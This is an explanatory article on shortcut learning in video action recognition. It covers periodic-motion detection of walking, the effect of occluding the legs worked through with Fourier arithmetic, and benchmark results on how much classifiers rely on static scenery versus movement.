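# Shortcut learning in video action recognition and robustness under occlusion

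## What is a shortcut in a video classifier, and when does a movement count as one?

Action recognition is the branch of computer vision in which programs name the action in a short video, such as walking, swinging a golf club or opening a door. Today's programs are neural networks that learn from thousands of labelled examples without being told which parts of the picture should matter. A network can therefore learn to name an action correctly by relying on something that merely tends to accompany it, which researchers call shortcut learning. This becomes a practical problem when something blocks part of the camera's view, such as a parked car in front of a pedestrian's legs, because the network may have relied on the part that is now hidden.

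### What goes in and what comes out

A video classifier receives a clip, which is a run of frames, often 8 to 64. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, write a clip as a block of numbers with four dimensions: colour channels, frames, height and width. A clip with three colour channels and 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 2.4 million numbers. The network turns them into one score for each action on a fixed list, and the action with the highest score is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test clips for which that answer matches the label. Unless the list includes "none of these", a clip of an unlisted action still gets the name of a listed one.

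Networks differ mainly in how they treat time. The simplest is a single-frame network, an ordinary image classifier applied to one frame or to several frames separately. It has no access to movement, so it cannot tell opening a door from closing one, as Strafforello (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Rethinking the objectives of computer vision systems*. This makes it a useful baseline, because whatever it gets right did not require motion.

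A 3D convolutional network slides small filters across height, width and time together, so a filter can respond to an edge's movement as well as to the edge itself. Each further layer draws on a longer stretch of video. Strafforello reports that the last layer draws on up to 99 frames in I3D, a popular network, and 217 in another, 3D ResNet. At 25 frames a second, 99 frames last about four seconds, enough for several steps. But the clip may be much shorter, and 16 consecutive frames last only 0.64 seconds, roughly one step. Whether a network can register a rhythm therefore depends partly on how its designers sample the frames.

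A two-stream network has one branch for the images and another for optical flow, which estimates how far and in which direction each point moves between frames. A video transformer cuts the clip into small patches and computes how much each patch should contribute to the description of the others. In the basic design, this directly links a foot in the first frame to a foot in the last. A skeleton-based model receives only the positions of the body's joints over time, which come from a depth camera or a separate program that estimates posture, so it has no information about scenery or clothing. It can still rely on a partial movement, and when a leg is hidden, the leg's joints are missing from the input or badly estimated.

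Much of the research uses the same few collections of labelled clips, and they differ in how much they can reveal about walking.

| Dataset | Material | Classes | Nearest classes to walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | about 13,000 clips from YouTube | 101 | walking with a dog |
| HMDB51 | about 6,800 clips, mostly from films | 51 | walk, run, climb stairs, ride bike |
| Kinetics-400 | about 300,000 ten-second clips from YouTube | 400 | walking the dog, marching, jogging |
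| Something-Something V2 | about 220,000 clips of hands and objects, filmed by volunteers and paid workers | 174 | none |
| NTU RGB+D | about 57,000 indoor recordings with 25 tracked joints | 60 | two people walking towards or away from each other |

Only HMDB51 has a plain class for walking. UCF101's walking class shows people walking dogs, so a network could do well on it by detecting the dog. Something-Something V2 has no walking class, but its labels require a network to use changes over time. The labels are templates, such as "moving something left" and "moving something right", or "covering something" and "uncovering something", and a single frame from the middle of a clip often fits both labels in a pair.

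### Why an ordinary test cannot show a shortcut

The standard definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. Many rules fit the training examples. Some fail on fresh examples from the same source because the network has memorised peculiarities of its training examples, which is overfitting. Shortcuts work on those fresh examples but fail when the source changes, while the intended solution works in both cases.

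Their illustration is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout very well. When the researchers break the link between position and shape, it drops to guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and not what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No score on pictures of the original kind can tell these rules apart. (A convolutional network would not have picked up the position rule, Geirhos and colleagues add, because its design makes position hard to use. So the shortcuts on offer depend on the network as well as on the data.)

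Researchers normally shuffle their video clips, train on one part and test on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, because both parts have the same mixture of contents. Suppose that every walking clip in a collection shows a park path and no other clip does. A network that detects paths and a network that detects steps would both score 100 per cent, however large the test set. An out-of-distribution test uses videos that differ systematically from the training videos, such as walkers in a corridor and cyclists on the path, and only the network that detects steps would still score well on it.

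A rise in accuracy can hide reliance on a shortcut. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, gave a video language model further training on multiple-choice questions built from Something-Something V2. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 49.1 to 89.6 per cent. But accuracy with the video withheld also rose, from 19.3 to 49.8 per cent, even though the researchers had first removed every question that the original model answered correctly in all three attempts without the video. On a different benchmark, with other videos and freely worded answers, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1 per cent, while accuracy without it rose from 21.3 to 38.3 per cent. The shortcut lay in the wording of the answers, which an ordinary video classifier never receives, so the result is not evidence about movement, but it does show that a large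 in-distribution gain can occur without any gain on other data.

For data from a new source to make a good test, Geirhos and colleagues require that it differ clearly from the training data, that most current models perform poorly on it, and that the intended solution be well defined. The last requirement is hard to meet when part of the body is hidden. If a wall covers a person from the waist down, even a careful observer may not be able to tell that the person is walking.

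### The path, the rhythm and the steps

A classifier could use at least three kinds of evidence to name the action in a video of someone walking through a park, and these fail in different ways.

The path is a spurious cue. It tends to be there when people walk, but adding or removing it does not change whether they walk. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates two origins for such cues. Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between walking and paths. Others come from how the data was collected, as when all the walkers in a dataset happen to pass the same bench. Either can mislead a network. The path is also a static cue, meaning that a single frame shows it. Static cues can be on the person as well as in the scenery. Li and colleagues give the examples of swimsuits for swimming and guitars for guitar playing. For walking,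 a dog's lead or a rucksack would be a similar cue.

Walking means taking alternating steps that carry the body along. Running also fits this description, so a dataset with a running class needs the further condition that a walker always has at least one foot on the ground. On a treadmill, the steps move the body relative to the belt but not the room. If the camera turns to follow the walker, the person stays in the middle of the picture while the background shifts. The background can therefore provide part of the evidence that the body is travelling, even though it can also be a source of shortcuts.

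The rhythm of the legs falls between the path and the full description. Walking produces periodic motion, meaning movement that repeats at a roughly constant interval, but that rhythm is an incomplete description of walking. A cyclist's legs also move with a steady rhythm, as do those of a soldier marching in place, so a rule that labels any such rhythm "walking" would mislabel both. The rule would also miss a person taking a first step from standing, who has not yet repeated any movement; someone picking their way across wet rocks, whose steps have no constant interval; and someone walking normally behind a low wall that hides their legs from the camera.

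Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to make this precise for text, using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, given an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, given an example that has neither. When the label is the verdict of a film review, the director's name scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity, since deleting it can reverse what a sentence claims, but low on sufficiency, since many sentences contain it without being negative.

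The paper tests no videos, so applying its distinction to walking is an inference. The path is like the director's name, while rhythmic leg movement is closer to "not". If that movement is removed from a typical clip of a walker, the person is usually no longer walking, so its necessity is high, though below one because of exceptions such as the first step and the wet rocks. If it is added to a clip of someone doing something else, the result may be a walker, a cyclist or a person marching in place, so its sufficiency is well below one.

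Even if rhythm is not sufficient for an action in this sense, it can be enough to pass a test, depending on which classes the test includes. If the classes are walking, sitting and waving, a network that responds only to rhythmic leg movement will make few mistakes. If they also include cycling and running, as in HMDB51, the same rule starts to fail even on an in-distribution test. Training on a dataset with few rhythmic actions therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn more than the rhythm.

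### Does an incomplete cue deserve the name?

Several authors would call a real attribute of a class a shortcut if the classifier relies on it alone. Geirhos and colleagues discuss image classifiers that label a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". Texture is a real attribute of elephants, and in their view an important one, but the network treats it as the whole definition and ignores shape. Strafforello gives leopard fur as an example of a shortcut. Leopards do have rosettes, but a classifier that relies only on them will also label a leopard-print coat "leopard". In roughly the same way, rhythm is a real part of walking, but a classifier that relies only on rhythm would label a cyclist as walking.

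A formal argument supports the same conclusion. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say that the field has no unified definition and propose one for problems with two classes. They define a core feature as one that has the same value for two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same label, and they prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut. Rhythm is not a core feature, because a walker and a cyclist share it but have different labels, while a first step and a steady stride differ in it but have the same label. The proof therefore doesn't rule rhythm out as a shortcut, but showing that it is one would require measurements on a particular model. Under their definition, a feature is a shortcut relative to another feature, depending on how the model treats pairs of inputs that agree on one feature and differ on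 the other.

The argument against calling rhythm a shortcut is that it is real evidence of walking. The 2024 survey uses the word shortcut only for a model's reliance on spurious features in place of relevant ones, and leg movement is hard to call irrelevant to walking. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training, but rhythm still helps after training in most videos of most walkers. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should depend on a necessary feature, and that this dependence becomes undesirable only when the model ignores other necessary features.

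Published usage supports both answers. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers on the subject and found that researchers rarely apply a causal definition. Instead, they judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, generalises to new data, resembles what a person would use, or does harm. Rhythm is acceptable by the first standard. By the second, it depends on how many cyclists appear in the new data, and by the third, on whether people use rhythm to recognise a walker.

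Shortcut learning can also be treated as a matter of degree. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They call a feature a potential shortcut if it is easier to extract and less reliable than the core feature. When the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some extent, so they define bias as the model's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. A standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable clue. Applied to walking, this definition would make some reliance on rhythm acceptable and count only the excess as bias. Hermann and colleagues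 could calculate the optimum because they built their data themselves, but nobody can do that for real footage of pedestrians.

The disagreement is much smaller if "shortcut" refers to the decision rule rather than the cue, which is how Geirhos and colleagues use the word. A classifier that labels anything with rhythmic leg movement as walking is using a shortcut, but one that weighs the rhythm together with posture and displacement is not. Trained video networks may follow the first rule, but this is a hypothesis, and none of these definitions provides evidence for it.

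Whether a feature is called a shortcut still affects training. A network can be trained to ignore park paths without losing anything it needs to recognise walking. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a language model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. If the same holds for movement, a designer who treats rhythm as a shortcut and trains the network to ignore it may end up with a worse recogniser of walking. The distinction also matters for occlusion. Even a network that uses all the relevant evidence will lose accuracy when a wall hides the legs, so the drop alone does not show whether the network relied on a shortcut.

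## How does periodic motion identify walking, and what does hiding the legs do to it?

Before neural networks became the main approach to action recognition, researchers wrote programs that explicitly looked for the rhythm of walking. Because people designed every step of these programs, the effect of hiding the legs can be calculated. The results do not necessarily apply to trained networks, which learn their decision rules, but they make the idea of recognising walking by its rhythm precise enough to examine.

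### Measuring a rhythm

Cutler and Davis (2000), in *Robust Real-Time Periodic Motion Detection, Analysis, and Applications*, call the motion of a point periodic if it repeats after a constant time p, apart from any travel of the body as a whole:

X(t + p) = X(t) + T(t)

X(t) is the position of the point at time t, and T(t) is the distance and direction of travel. The period is the smallest p for which this holds, and the frequency is 1/p, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. For a walker, one full cycle is a stride, made up of one step with each leg. Real strides only approximate this definition. Seitz and Dyer (1994), in *Detecting Irregularities in Cyclic Motion*, point out that the period of a real movement varies slightly from cycle to cycle, so Cutler and Davis require only that it stay roughly constant over a few cycles.

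The usual way to find the frequency is a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal varies at each of a series of frequencies. If x(tₙ) is the position of a point in frame n and the clip has N frames, the power at frequency f is

P(f) = a(f)² + b(f)²

a(f) = (2/N) Σ x(tₙ) cos(2πf tₙ)

b(f) = (2/N) Σ x(tₙ) sin(2πf tₙ)

Each sum adds up the frame-by-frame products of the signal and a test wave of frequency f. If the signal rises and falls in time with the wave, most of the products are positive and the sum is large; otherwise, positive and negative products cancel. There are two test waves, a quarter of a cycle apart, because the walker may be at any point in the stride when the clip begins. With this scaling, a pure wave that swings between −A and A has power A² at its own frequency.

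### From a rhythm to the name of an action

Polana and Nelson (1997) report in *Detection and Recognition of Periodic, Nonrigid Motion* that repetition is a strong enough cue to find a moving person and name the activity without a model of arms and legs. Their 1994 conference paper, *Low Level Recognition of Human Motion*, describes the steps. The program finds pixels that move independently of the background, groups them into one object and follows it. It then shifts and rescales the frames so that the person stays centered at a constant size, lays a grid over the person, and adds up the movement in each cell. This gives one signal per cell, and for a walker each signal should repeat.

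The program calculates a periodicity score from these signals. Cutler and Davis describe this score as the energy at the strongest frequency and its multiples, minus the energy at the frequencies halfway between them, on a normalised scale. If the score is high enough, the program cuts the video into cycles, averages them into one and compares it with a stored template for each activity.

In *Recognizing Activities* (1994), Polana and Nelson's program identified an activity by its template, and used rhythm mainly to find the activity and line up its cycles for comparison. The program divided the picture into a four-by-four grid and the cycle into six parts, so a template consists of 96 numbers that record how much movement occurs where and when. Two activities with the same frequency can have quite different templates. The program identified all 40 test samples correctly, but it had only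 seven activities to choose from (among them walking and running on a treadmill, jumping jacks and a swimming toy frog), and most samples showed the same actor under the same conditions as the stored examples. In *Detecting Activities* (1993), Polana and Nelson had written that it was not clear how useful periodicity alone would be for recognition.

Cutler and Davis compare whole images of the person instead of adding up movement in cells. After tracking the person and bringing all the cut-out images to the same size, their program calculates a difference for every pair of times:

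S(t₁, t₂) = Σ |O(x, y, t₁) − O(x, y, t₂)|

O(x, y, t) is the brightness of pixel (x, y) in the cut-out image at time t, and the sum runs over all pixels in the image. The program also shifts one image slightly against the other and keeps the lowest total, which compensates for tracking errors. The totals for all pairs of images form a self-similarity matrix, with time along both axes. A low value means the two images look alike. The main diagonal is zero because every image is identical to itself, and repeated motion produces more lines of low values parallel to it. The program treats each column of the matrix as a signal, averages the power spectra of the columns, and accepts a peak as a rhythm if it exceeds the mean power by more than three standard deviations.

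For people, the matrix also contains lines at right angles to the diagonal. A leg that swings forward and then back passes through the same positions twice, so a pose from the first half of the swing resembles one from the second half. In Cutler and Davis's footage of a running dog, no two frames within a cycle resembled each other in this way. Their program uses this difference to sort moving objects into people, dogs and everything else. It works with very little detail, and one runner, filmed from an aircraft, measured only 12 by 7 pixels. But it does not separate walkers from runners, and the test collection contained only four sequences of dogs. A similar test might separate pedalling from walking, since a cyclist's foot moves in a circle and does not retrace its path. Cutler and Davis did not try this, and a cyclist's thighs do swing up and down, which could make the two harder to tell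 apart.

Later methods kept the matrix but changed its inputs. Karvounas, Oikonomidis and Argyros (2019), in *ReActNet*, replaced raw brightness with features from a neural network and trained a second, small network to find the stretches of a video that repeat. They note that Fourier methods work well on clean signals but fail when the signal is very noisy or its character changes over time. Their program marks where repetition occurs but does not name the action.

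A pendulum also has a rhythm, and so does a person with a skipping rope, yet neither is going anywhere. For this reason Kang and Wildes (2021), in *Detecting Biological Locomotion in Video*, combine oscillation with other evidence. Their program tracks points on a moving object and calculates four quantities:

- how far the centre of the object travels;
- how large the swing of its points is, taken as the largest magnitude in the Fourier transform of their paths;
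- how asymmetric the swing is, from the areas under the path before and after its highest point, because a foot rises steeply as it pushes off and then follows a longer, flatter curve;
- how far the points move in a different direction from the whole, calculated as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two movements.

The program converts each quantity to a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores, so one low score lowers the result. In a demonstration with five objects, only the walking person scored high on all four quantities. A toy car lacked oscillation, a pendulum lacked travel, a rolling ball lacked asymmetry, and the parts of a bouncing ball moved in the same direction as the whole. The asymmetry score applies only to objects that move roughly at right angles to gravity. A bird or a fish would also pass, since the program detects animals that travel, not walking in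 particular. Kang and Wildes would reject an animal on a treadmill because it does not change its position in the world, whereas Polana and Nelson used treadmill clips as examples of walking.

### One ankle, filmed for two seconds

A simplified walker shows the signal available to a rhythm detector. Suppose the horizontal position of one ankle, measured from the hip, is x(t) = A sin(2πt), with t in seconds and positive values in front of the hip. The walker then takes one stride a second. The asymmetry that Kang and Wildes measure implies that a real ankle does not follow a perfect sine wave, but using one keeps the arithmetic short. A camera films 64 frames at 32 frames a second, which covers two seconds, or two strides.

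In a two-second clip, the Fourier transform has frequency bins every 0.5 Hz from 0.5 to 16 Hz. At 1 Hz, b is (2/64) times the sum of A sin²(2πt) over the 64 frames. The squared sine averages one half, so the sum is 32A and b equals A. The other sum, a, is zero, so the power is A². In all other bins the products cancel and the power is zero, which leaves a single peak at 1 Hz. The mean power over the 32 bins is 0.03A² and the standard deviation is 0.17A². If we apply the rule that Cutler and Davis use for their matrix columns directly to this signal, a peak has to exceed about 0.55A², and the ankle's peak of A² is well above that.

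The other ankle is half a stride behind, at −A sin(2πt), and the signed distance between the two is 2A sin(2πt), which also repeats once a second. But in a small or blurred picture, the left and right legs may be indistinguishable, and then only the unsigned spread, 2A|sin(2πt)|, is visible. It is widest when the left foot is in front and again half a second later, when the right foot is, so it repeats twice a second. Its spectrum has no component at 1 Hz and a strong one at 2 Hz, of amplitude 8A/(3π), or about 0.85A.

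Cutler and Davis found both rhythms in one real walker, filmed from slightly off to the side so that only one arm was fully visible. They split the image into horizontal bands. The lower half of the body, with the legs, repeated its motion about every 0.5 seconds, while the band with the visible arm repeated about every second. Likewise, the motion of the runner filmed from the air had frequency peaks at 1.3 and 2.6 Hz. A detector may therefore report either the stride frequency or the step frequency for the same person, depending on what it can distinguish.

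### How much of the rhythm fits into a clip

Eight consecutive frames of this film last 0.25 seconds, a quarter of a stride. If the clip begins when the ankle passes under the hip, the ankle moves forward in every frame and ends at 0.98A, so no position repeats. A clip that begins an eighth of a second later shows the ankle reaching its furthest point and starting back. It passes through some positions twice, but in opposite directions, so the clip still doesn't show a second cycle. A Fourier transform of either clip can't isolate the stride or step frequency, because its lowest bin above zero is at 4 Hz, higher than both.

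| Frames taken from the film | Time covered | Strides | Steps | Spacing of bins | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 consecutive | 2 s | 2 | 4 | 0.5 Hz | 16 Hz |
| 32 consecutive | 1 s | 1 | 2 | 1 Hz | 16 Hz |
| 16 consecutive | 0.5 s | ½ | 1 | 2 Hz | 16 Hz |
| 8 consecutive | 0.25 s | ¼ | ½ | 4 Hz | 16 Hz |
| every 8th frame, 8 in all | 2 s | 2 | 4 | 0.5 Hz | 2 Hz |

A 32-frame clip contains one whole stride, so only the steps occur twice. Its spectrum has a peak at 1 Hz, but that peak does not show that the stride repeats. A Fourier transform treats a clip as if it ran in a loop, so a single swing of the leg produces the same peak whether or not the person makes another.

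Practical detectors need much more than the minimum. Polana and Nelson used at least four cycles to find the frequency reliably, because the background behind a travelling person adds a lot of non-repeating movement. Four strides at one per second would fill 128 frames of the example. Cutler and Davis used 100 frames at 30 frames per second for their object classifier.

Real recordings of walking are close to the example. *GaitFormer* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports that a walking cycle takes about 30 frames in CASIA-B, a collection often used for identifying people by their gait.

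Spreading the frames out covers more strides with the same number of frames, but it lowers the highest frequency the clip can represent. Cutler and Davis assume a frame rate of at least double the highest frequency in the movement. Taking every eighth frame of the example leaves four frames a second, which is exactly double the step frequency, and at that limit what the frames show depends on when the clip begins. If it begins as the ankles pass each other, their spread alternates between 0 and 2A. If it begins an eighth of a second later, the spread is 1.41A in every frame, and the legs appear not to move relative to each other. The signed position of one ankle would still show the rhythm, since it repeats at 1 Hz and four frames a second is well over double that.

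Kang and Wildes start from very short tracks because tracked points drift from their true positions over time. Each initial track has 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames a second, and the program joins tracks where it can. Since a track may not contain a complete cycle, the program places copies of it end to end before measuring asymmetry, so the repetition in such a track comes from the copying. The measure of oscillation does not require repetition either, because it records how large a swing is, not whether another follows. The program can therefore respond to half a second of walking without having observed any rhythm.

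### Hiding the ankle for half of every stride

Suppose a long coat trailing behind the walker hides the ankle whenever it is behind the hip. A program that receives joint positions needs a value for the missing ones, and zero is a common placeholder. The program then receives A sin(2πt) while the ankle is in front of the hip and zero for the rest of the stride.

This new signal is exactly half the sum of the original and its unsigned version:

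y(t) = ½ A sin(2πt) + ½ A|sin(2πt)|

The two halves add up to the true position when the ankle is in front and cancel when it is behind. The first half contributes a 1 Hz component of amplitude A/2. The second, being unsigned, contributes a mean above zero and a component at 2 Hz. The table compares the results with the earlier signals.

| Signal | Mean | Amplitude at 1 Hz | Amplitude at 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
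| One ankle, always visible | 0 | A | 0 |
| Unsigned spread of both ankles | 4A/π ≈ 1.27A | 0 | 8A/(3π) ≈ 0.85A |
| One ankle, hidden when behind the hip | A/π ≈ 0.32A | A/2 | 2A/(3π) ≈ 0.21A |
| One ankle, always hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2 Hz component here arises because the ankle disappears and the program fills the gap with zeros, not because the leg moves faster. The mean also changes, as if the ankle were, on average, in front of the hip.

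A periodicity detector would still find the walker. The power at 1 Hz has fallen to a quarter, 0.25A², but the three-standard-deviation threshold has also fallen, to about 0.14A², because it depends on the spectrum. Polana and Nelson's periodicity score would not fall in this idealised case, because the altered signal still repeats exactly once a second and so all its energy lies at 1 Hz and its multiples. The detector would tolerate less noise, though, since a quarter of the noise power previously needed to hide the peak would now be enough. Even when detection succeeds, the walker would match the template less closely, because the grid cells behind the body contain less leg movement than the stored example of walking.

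Frames in which the coat hides the ankle add false matches to a self-similarity matrix. If the coat looks the same each time, any two of these frames will match at that spot, wherever the ankle really is. About a quarter of all pairs consist of two such frames, so about a quarter of the ankle's matrix becomes zero regardless of how the leg moves.

Some of this damage is avoidable. A program with a record of which frames are missing could assume that the movement is a 1 Hz sine wave, fit that wave to the visible half of each swing, and recover the full amplitude A if there is no noise. Holding the last visible position or drawing a straight line across the gap would not help, because in this example the ankle is level with the hip both when it disappears and when it comes back.

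### When the legs stay out of sight

When a wall hides both legs for the whole clip, the program has no ankle positions to fit. If it fills in zeros, the ankle signal has no power at any frequency, the same as for a person standing still with the ankle under the hip. Any remaining evidence of walking has to come from other parts of the body or from the person's movement through the scene.

The arms normally swing once per stride, so a single visible arm preserves the 1 Hz rhythm, but it is an unreliable substitute for the legs. Cutler and Davis filmed a man who put his hands in his pockets halfway through a 200-frame sequence and kept walking. The spectrum for the upper 60 per cent of his body had a significant peak for the first 100 frames and none for the last 100. If a wall had hidden his legs, the program would have detected no rhythm in the second half.

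The head and trunk rise and fall slightly with each step, at 2 Hz in the example, but this movement is easy to miss. Cutler and Davis divided one walker into bands, and the band with the head and shoulders showed no periodic motion. The walker was only about 20 pixels high. If he was 1.7 metres tall, each pixel covered 8.5 centimetres, which is more than a head usually rises in a step. Their program also centres the person in every frame and searches for the small shift that gives the best match, which would remove some of this movement even in a sharper picture.

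A person's travel along the wall is still visible when their legs are hidden, but programs that centre the person in the frame discard it. Travel would not identify walking anyway, because a cyclist or someone in a wheelchair also moves steadily along behind a wall. Kang and Wildes score travel separately, but they multiply their scores, so a person whose visible parts hardly swing would get a low combined score however far they went.

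### An occluder with a rhythm of its own

When an occluder passes in front of the walker repeatedly, the amount of rhythm lost depends on which part of the swing is hidden, as well as for how long. Suppose someone walks past a row of broad columns that hide the ankle twice a second, for a quarter of a second each time. The ankle is out of sight for half the clip, as it was behind the coat. If the columns cover the middle of the swing, where the ankle is close to the hip, the amplitude at 1 Hz is still 0.82A. If they cover the two ends, it drops to 0.18A.

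Periodic occlusion also adds new frequencies. Hiding and revealing the ankle amounts to multiplying its position by a signal that switches between 0 and 1, and the product of two periodic signals contains the sum and difference of their frequencies. Here the ankle moves at 1 Hz and the occluder at 2 Hz, so the product has a 3 Hz component that is in neither the leg's motion nor the occluder's, with an amplitude of A/π, or about 0.32A.

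The occluder can even create a periodic signal when the person is still. If somebody stands with one foot a distance c in front of the hip, and something hides that foot twice a second for half of each cycle, the recorded position jumps between c and 0. This signal has a 2 Hz component with an amplitude of about 0.64c, at the same frequency as the steps in the example. A program that compares images could make the same mistake, because frames with the occluder in the same place look alike.

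Irregular interference disrupts a periodicity detector less than periodic interference does, because it does not build up a peak. Polana and Nelson added the movement of windblown leaves to clips of walking. Their program tolerated leaves that moved half as much as the walker, and its performance beyond that was "degraded, but still useful". However, the experiment was not designed to hide the legs.

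A second pedestrian is a harder case, since the legs in front move at nearly the same frequency as the legs behind them. Polana and Nelson's tracker handles the crossing by predicting the first person's position from their speed in the preceding frames and combining that prediction with the movement it finds there. In their demonstration, it stayed with the right person while another walked in front, but this does not show that the program could still recognise the walking during the crossing.

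### A rhythm inside a network is not yet a decision rule

These calculations describe a periodicity detector, and a trained network may work differently. It might respond to the direction of a single swing, the shape of the legs or the pavement, in which case a change in the 1 Hz peak would have no particular effect on its output.

Finding a rhythm in a network's features also does not show that the network uses it to recognise the action. In *Energy-based Periodicity Mining with Deep Features for Action Repetition Counting*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2020) took features from networks trained to recognise the actions in Kinetics, with 1,024 numbers for each frame. They reduced these to the single combination that varied most over the video, which rose and fell with the action clearly enough to count repetitions. But one of their networks processes each frame separately, so its features repeat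 only because the person's poses do.

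## Do video classifiers recognise the scene and objects instead of the movement?

Researchers test what a network's predictions depend on by changing only one part of a video and counting how often the network still classifies the action correctly. Most of this work concerns scenery and objects. It shows that networks rely heavily on static cues, although several also make measurable use of movement.

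### How much a still picture gives away

Many action labels contain the name of an object or imply a place. *SemanticMoments* (2026) gives the examples of a cello for "playing cello" and a razor for "shaving beard". Li and colleagues cite results that show how well a classifier can do with such cues. TSN, a network that combines its predictions from separate frames, reached 83.03 per cent on UCF101 and 70.60 per cent on Kinetics-400 with three frames per video, but only 48.95 per cent on HMDB51, even with eight frames.

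Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, tried to reduce this reliance by discouraging networks, during training, from encoding the scene and from naming an action when a mask covered the person. Kowal and colleagues (2022) examined individual units, the separate channels that a layer computes, by comparing each unit's responses to pairs of videos. A unit encodes static information if it responds alike to two videos with the same appearance but different movement, and dynamic information if it responds alike to two videos with the same movement but different appearance. They found both kinds of unit, as well as units that mix the two, and most of the networks were biased towards static information.

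*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network's embedding, the list of numbers that summarises a clip. It reports how similar the embedding of a clip is to the embedding of a single frame repeated for the same length, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The average was 0.863 for VideoPrism, 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.343 for V-JEPA 2, so networks differ a lot in how much of the embedding a still frame can reproduce. But similarity does not measure accuracy, and VideoPrism's accuracy on the still clips was close to chance even though its embedding had hardly changed. Only testing a network's answers can show how much it depends on static cues to name actions.

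### Replacing the background and stopping the movement

Li and colleagues built two sets of test videos for this purpose. In the first, SCUBA (from "static cues in the background"), the actor keeps moving but the scenery is new. A mask marks which pixels belong to the actor, and each frame is calculated as

new frame = mask × original frame + (1 − mask) × new background

The mask is 1 on the actor and 0 elsewhere. For Kinetics-400, it is also 1 on the most prominent object, so a guitar usually stays with the guitarist. The new background is a photograph of a random place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes, and it stays the same throughout the clip. To check how much scene information remained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on scene features alone. Its accuracy was 6 to 7.5 times lower on the edited Kinetics videos than on the originals, so the edit had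 removed most of the useful scene information.

The second set, SCUFO ("static cues in the foreground"), removes the movement as well. The researchers picked one random frame from each SCUBA video and repeated it for the length of the clip. A network that correctly classifies the action in such a video must be using the actor's appearance, equipment or posture.

Each still SCUFO video has a moving SCUBA counterpart, which allows a third measure, contrasted accuracy. This is the share of pairs in which the network classifies the moving video correctly and the still one incorrectly, so it counts the successes that depended on motion.

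TSM, an image network that passes some of its features between neighbouring frames, scored 71.13 per cent on ordinary Kinetics-400 videos, 37.39 per cent on SCUBA and 17.22 per cent on SCUFO. The figures are from a single training run with eight frames per clip. Random guessing among 400 labels would give 0.25 per cent, so TSM could name the action in many SCUFO clips without the original scenery or any movement.

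TSM classified 37.39 per cent of the SCUBA videos correctly. Its contrasted accuracy, the share of pairs where it was right on the moving version but wrong on the still one, was 22.80 per cent. It was right on both versions in 14.59 per cent of pairs (37.39 minus 22.80), so about 39 per cent of its SCUBA successes needed no motion. In another 2.63 per cent of pairs it was right only on the still version, and in the remaining 60 per cent it was wrong on both.

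Even if TSM can classify a video correctly without motion, it may still have used the movement when it was present. A correct classification from a still frame does not always rely on a shortcut either, because the frame can show a posture that is part of the action, such as a golfer's at the top of the swing.

### How large is the loss from changing the scenery?

The fall from 71.13 to 37.39 per cent may not be due only to the missing background. The first result covers the whole validation set of about 20,000 videos, while the second covers only the 10,190 with usable masks. TSM was also not trained on cut-out figures, so some of its errors may come from the editing.

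Li and colleagues checked that the actions remained recognisable by showing the edited videos to paid workers, who confirmed the action in 85.19 per cent of the Kinetics videos. For each video, three workers received one label and answered "yes", "no" or "can't tell" when asked whether the moving parts showed that action, and the majority decided. Half of the edited videos came with a wrong label, and the researchers excluded workers who accepted too many of these. The check shows that the movement is still visible after editing, but the workers' figure is not comparable with TSM's 37.39 per cent, because TSM had to choose among 400 labels.

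Accuracy falls much less on unedited footage. TSM scored 57.86 per cent on ARAS, a collection of real videos that show Kinetics actions in rare scenes. That is about 13 points below its ordinary score, compared with a drop of about 34 points on SCUBA. Editing may explain part of the difference. The gap may also arise because a rare scene can still contain some of the usual surroundings, whereas a striped background contains none.

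Newer networks do better on SCUBA, but much of the improvement remains when the movement is removed. The table's SCUBA and SCUFO columns show averages over the three kinds of background, and its last column repeats the calculation made above for TSM.

| Network | Ordinary videos (%) | SCUBA (%) | SCUFO (%) | Contrasted accuracy (%) | SCUBA successes that needed no motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
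| SlowFast | 65.63 | 35.79 | 20.81 | 18.98 | 47% |
| TSM | 71.13 | 37.39 | 17.22 | 22.80 | 39% |
| Swin-T | 73.95 | 41.74 | 18.17 | 25.93 | 38% |
| VideoMAE | 80.00 | 52.45 | 24.68 | 29.76 | 43% |
| X-CLIP | 84.13 | 56.11 | 33.47 | 25.34 | 55% |
| UniformerV2 | 87.84 | 68.45 | 43.98 | 26.97 | 61% |

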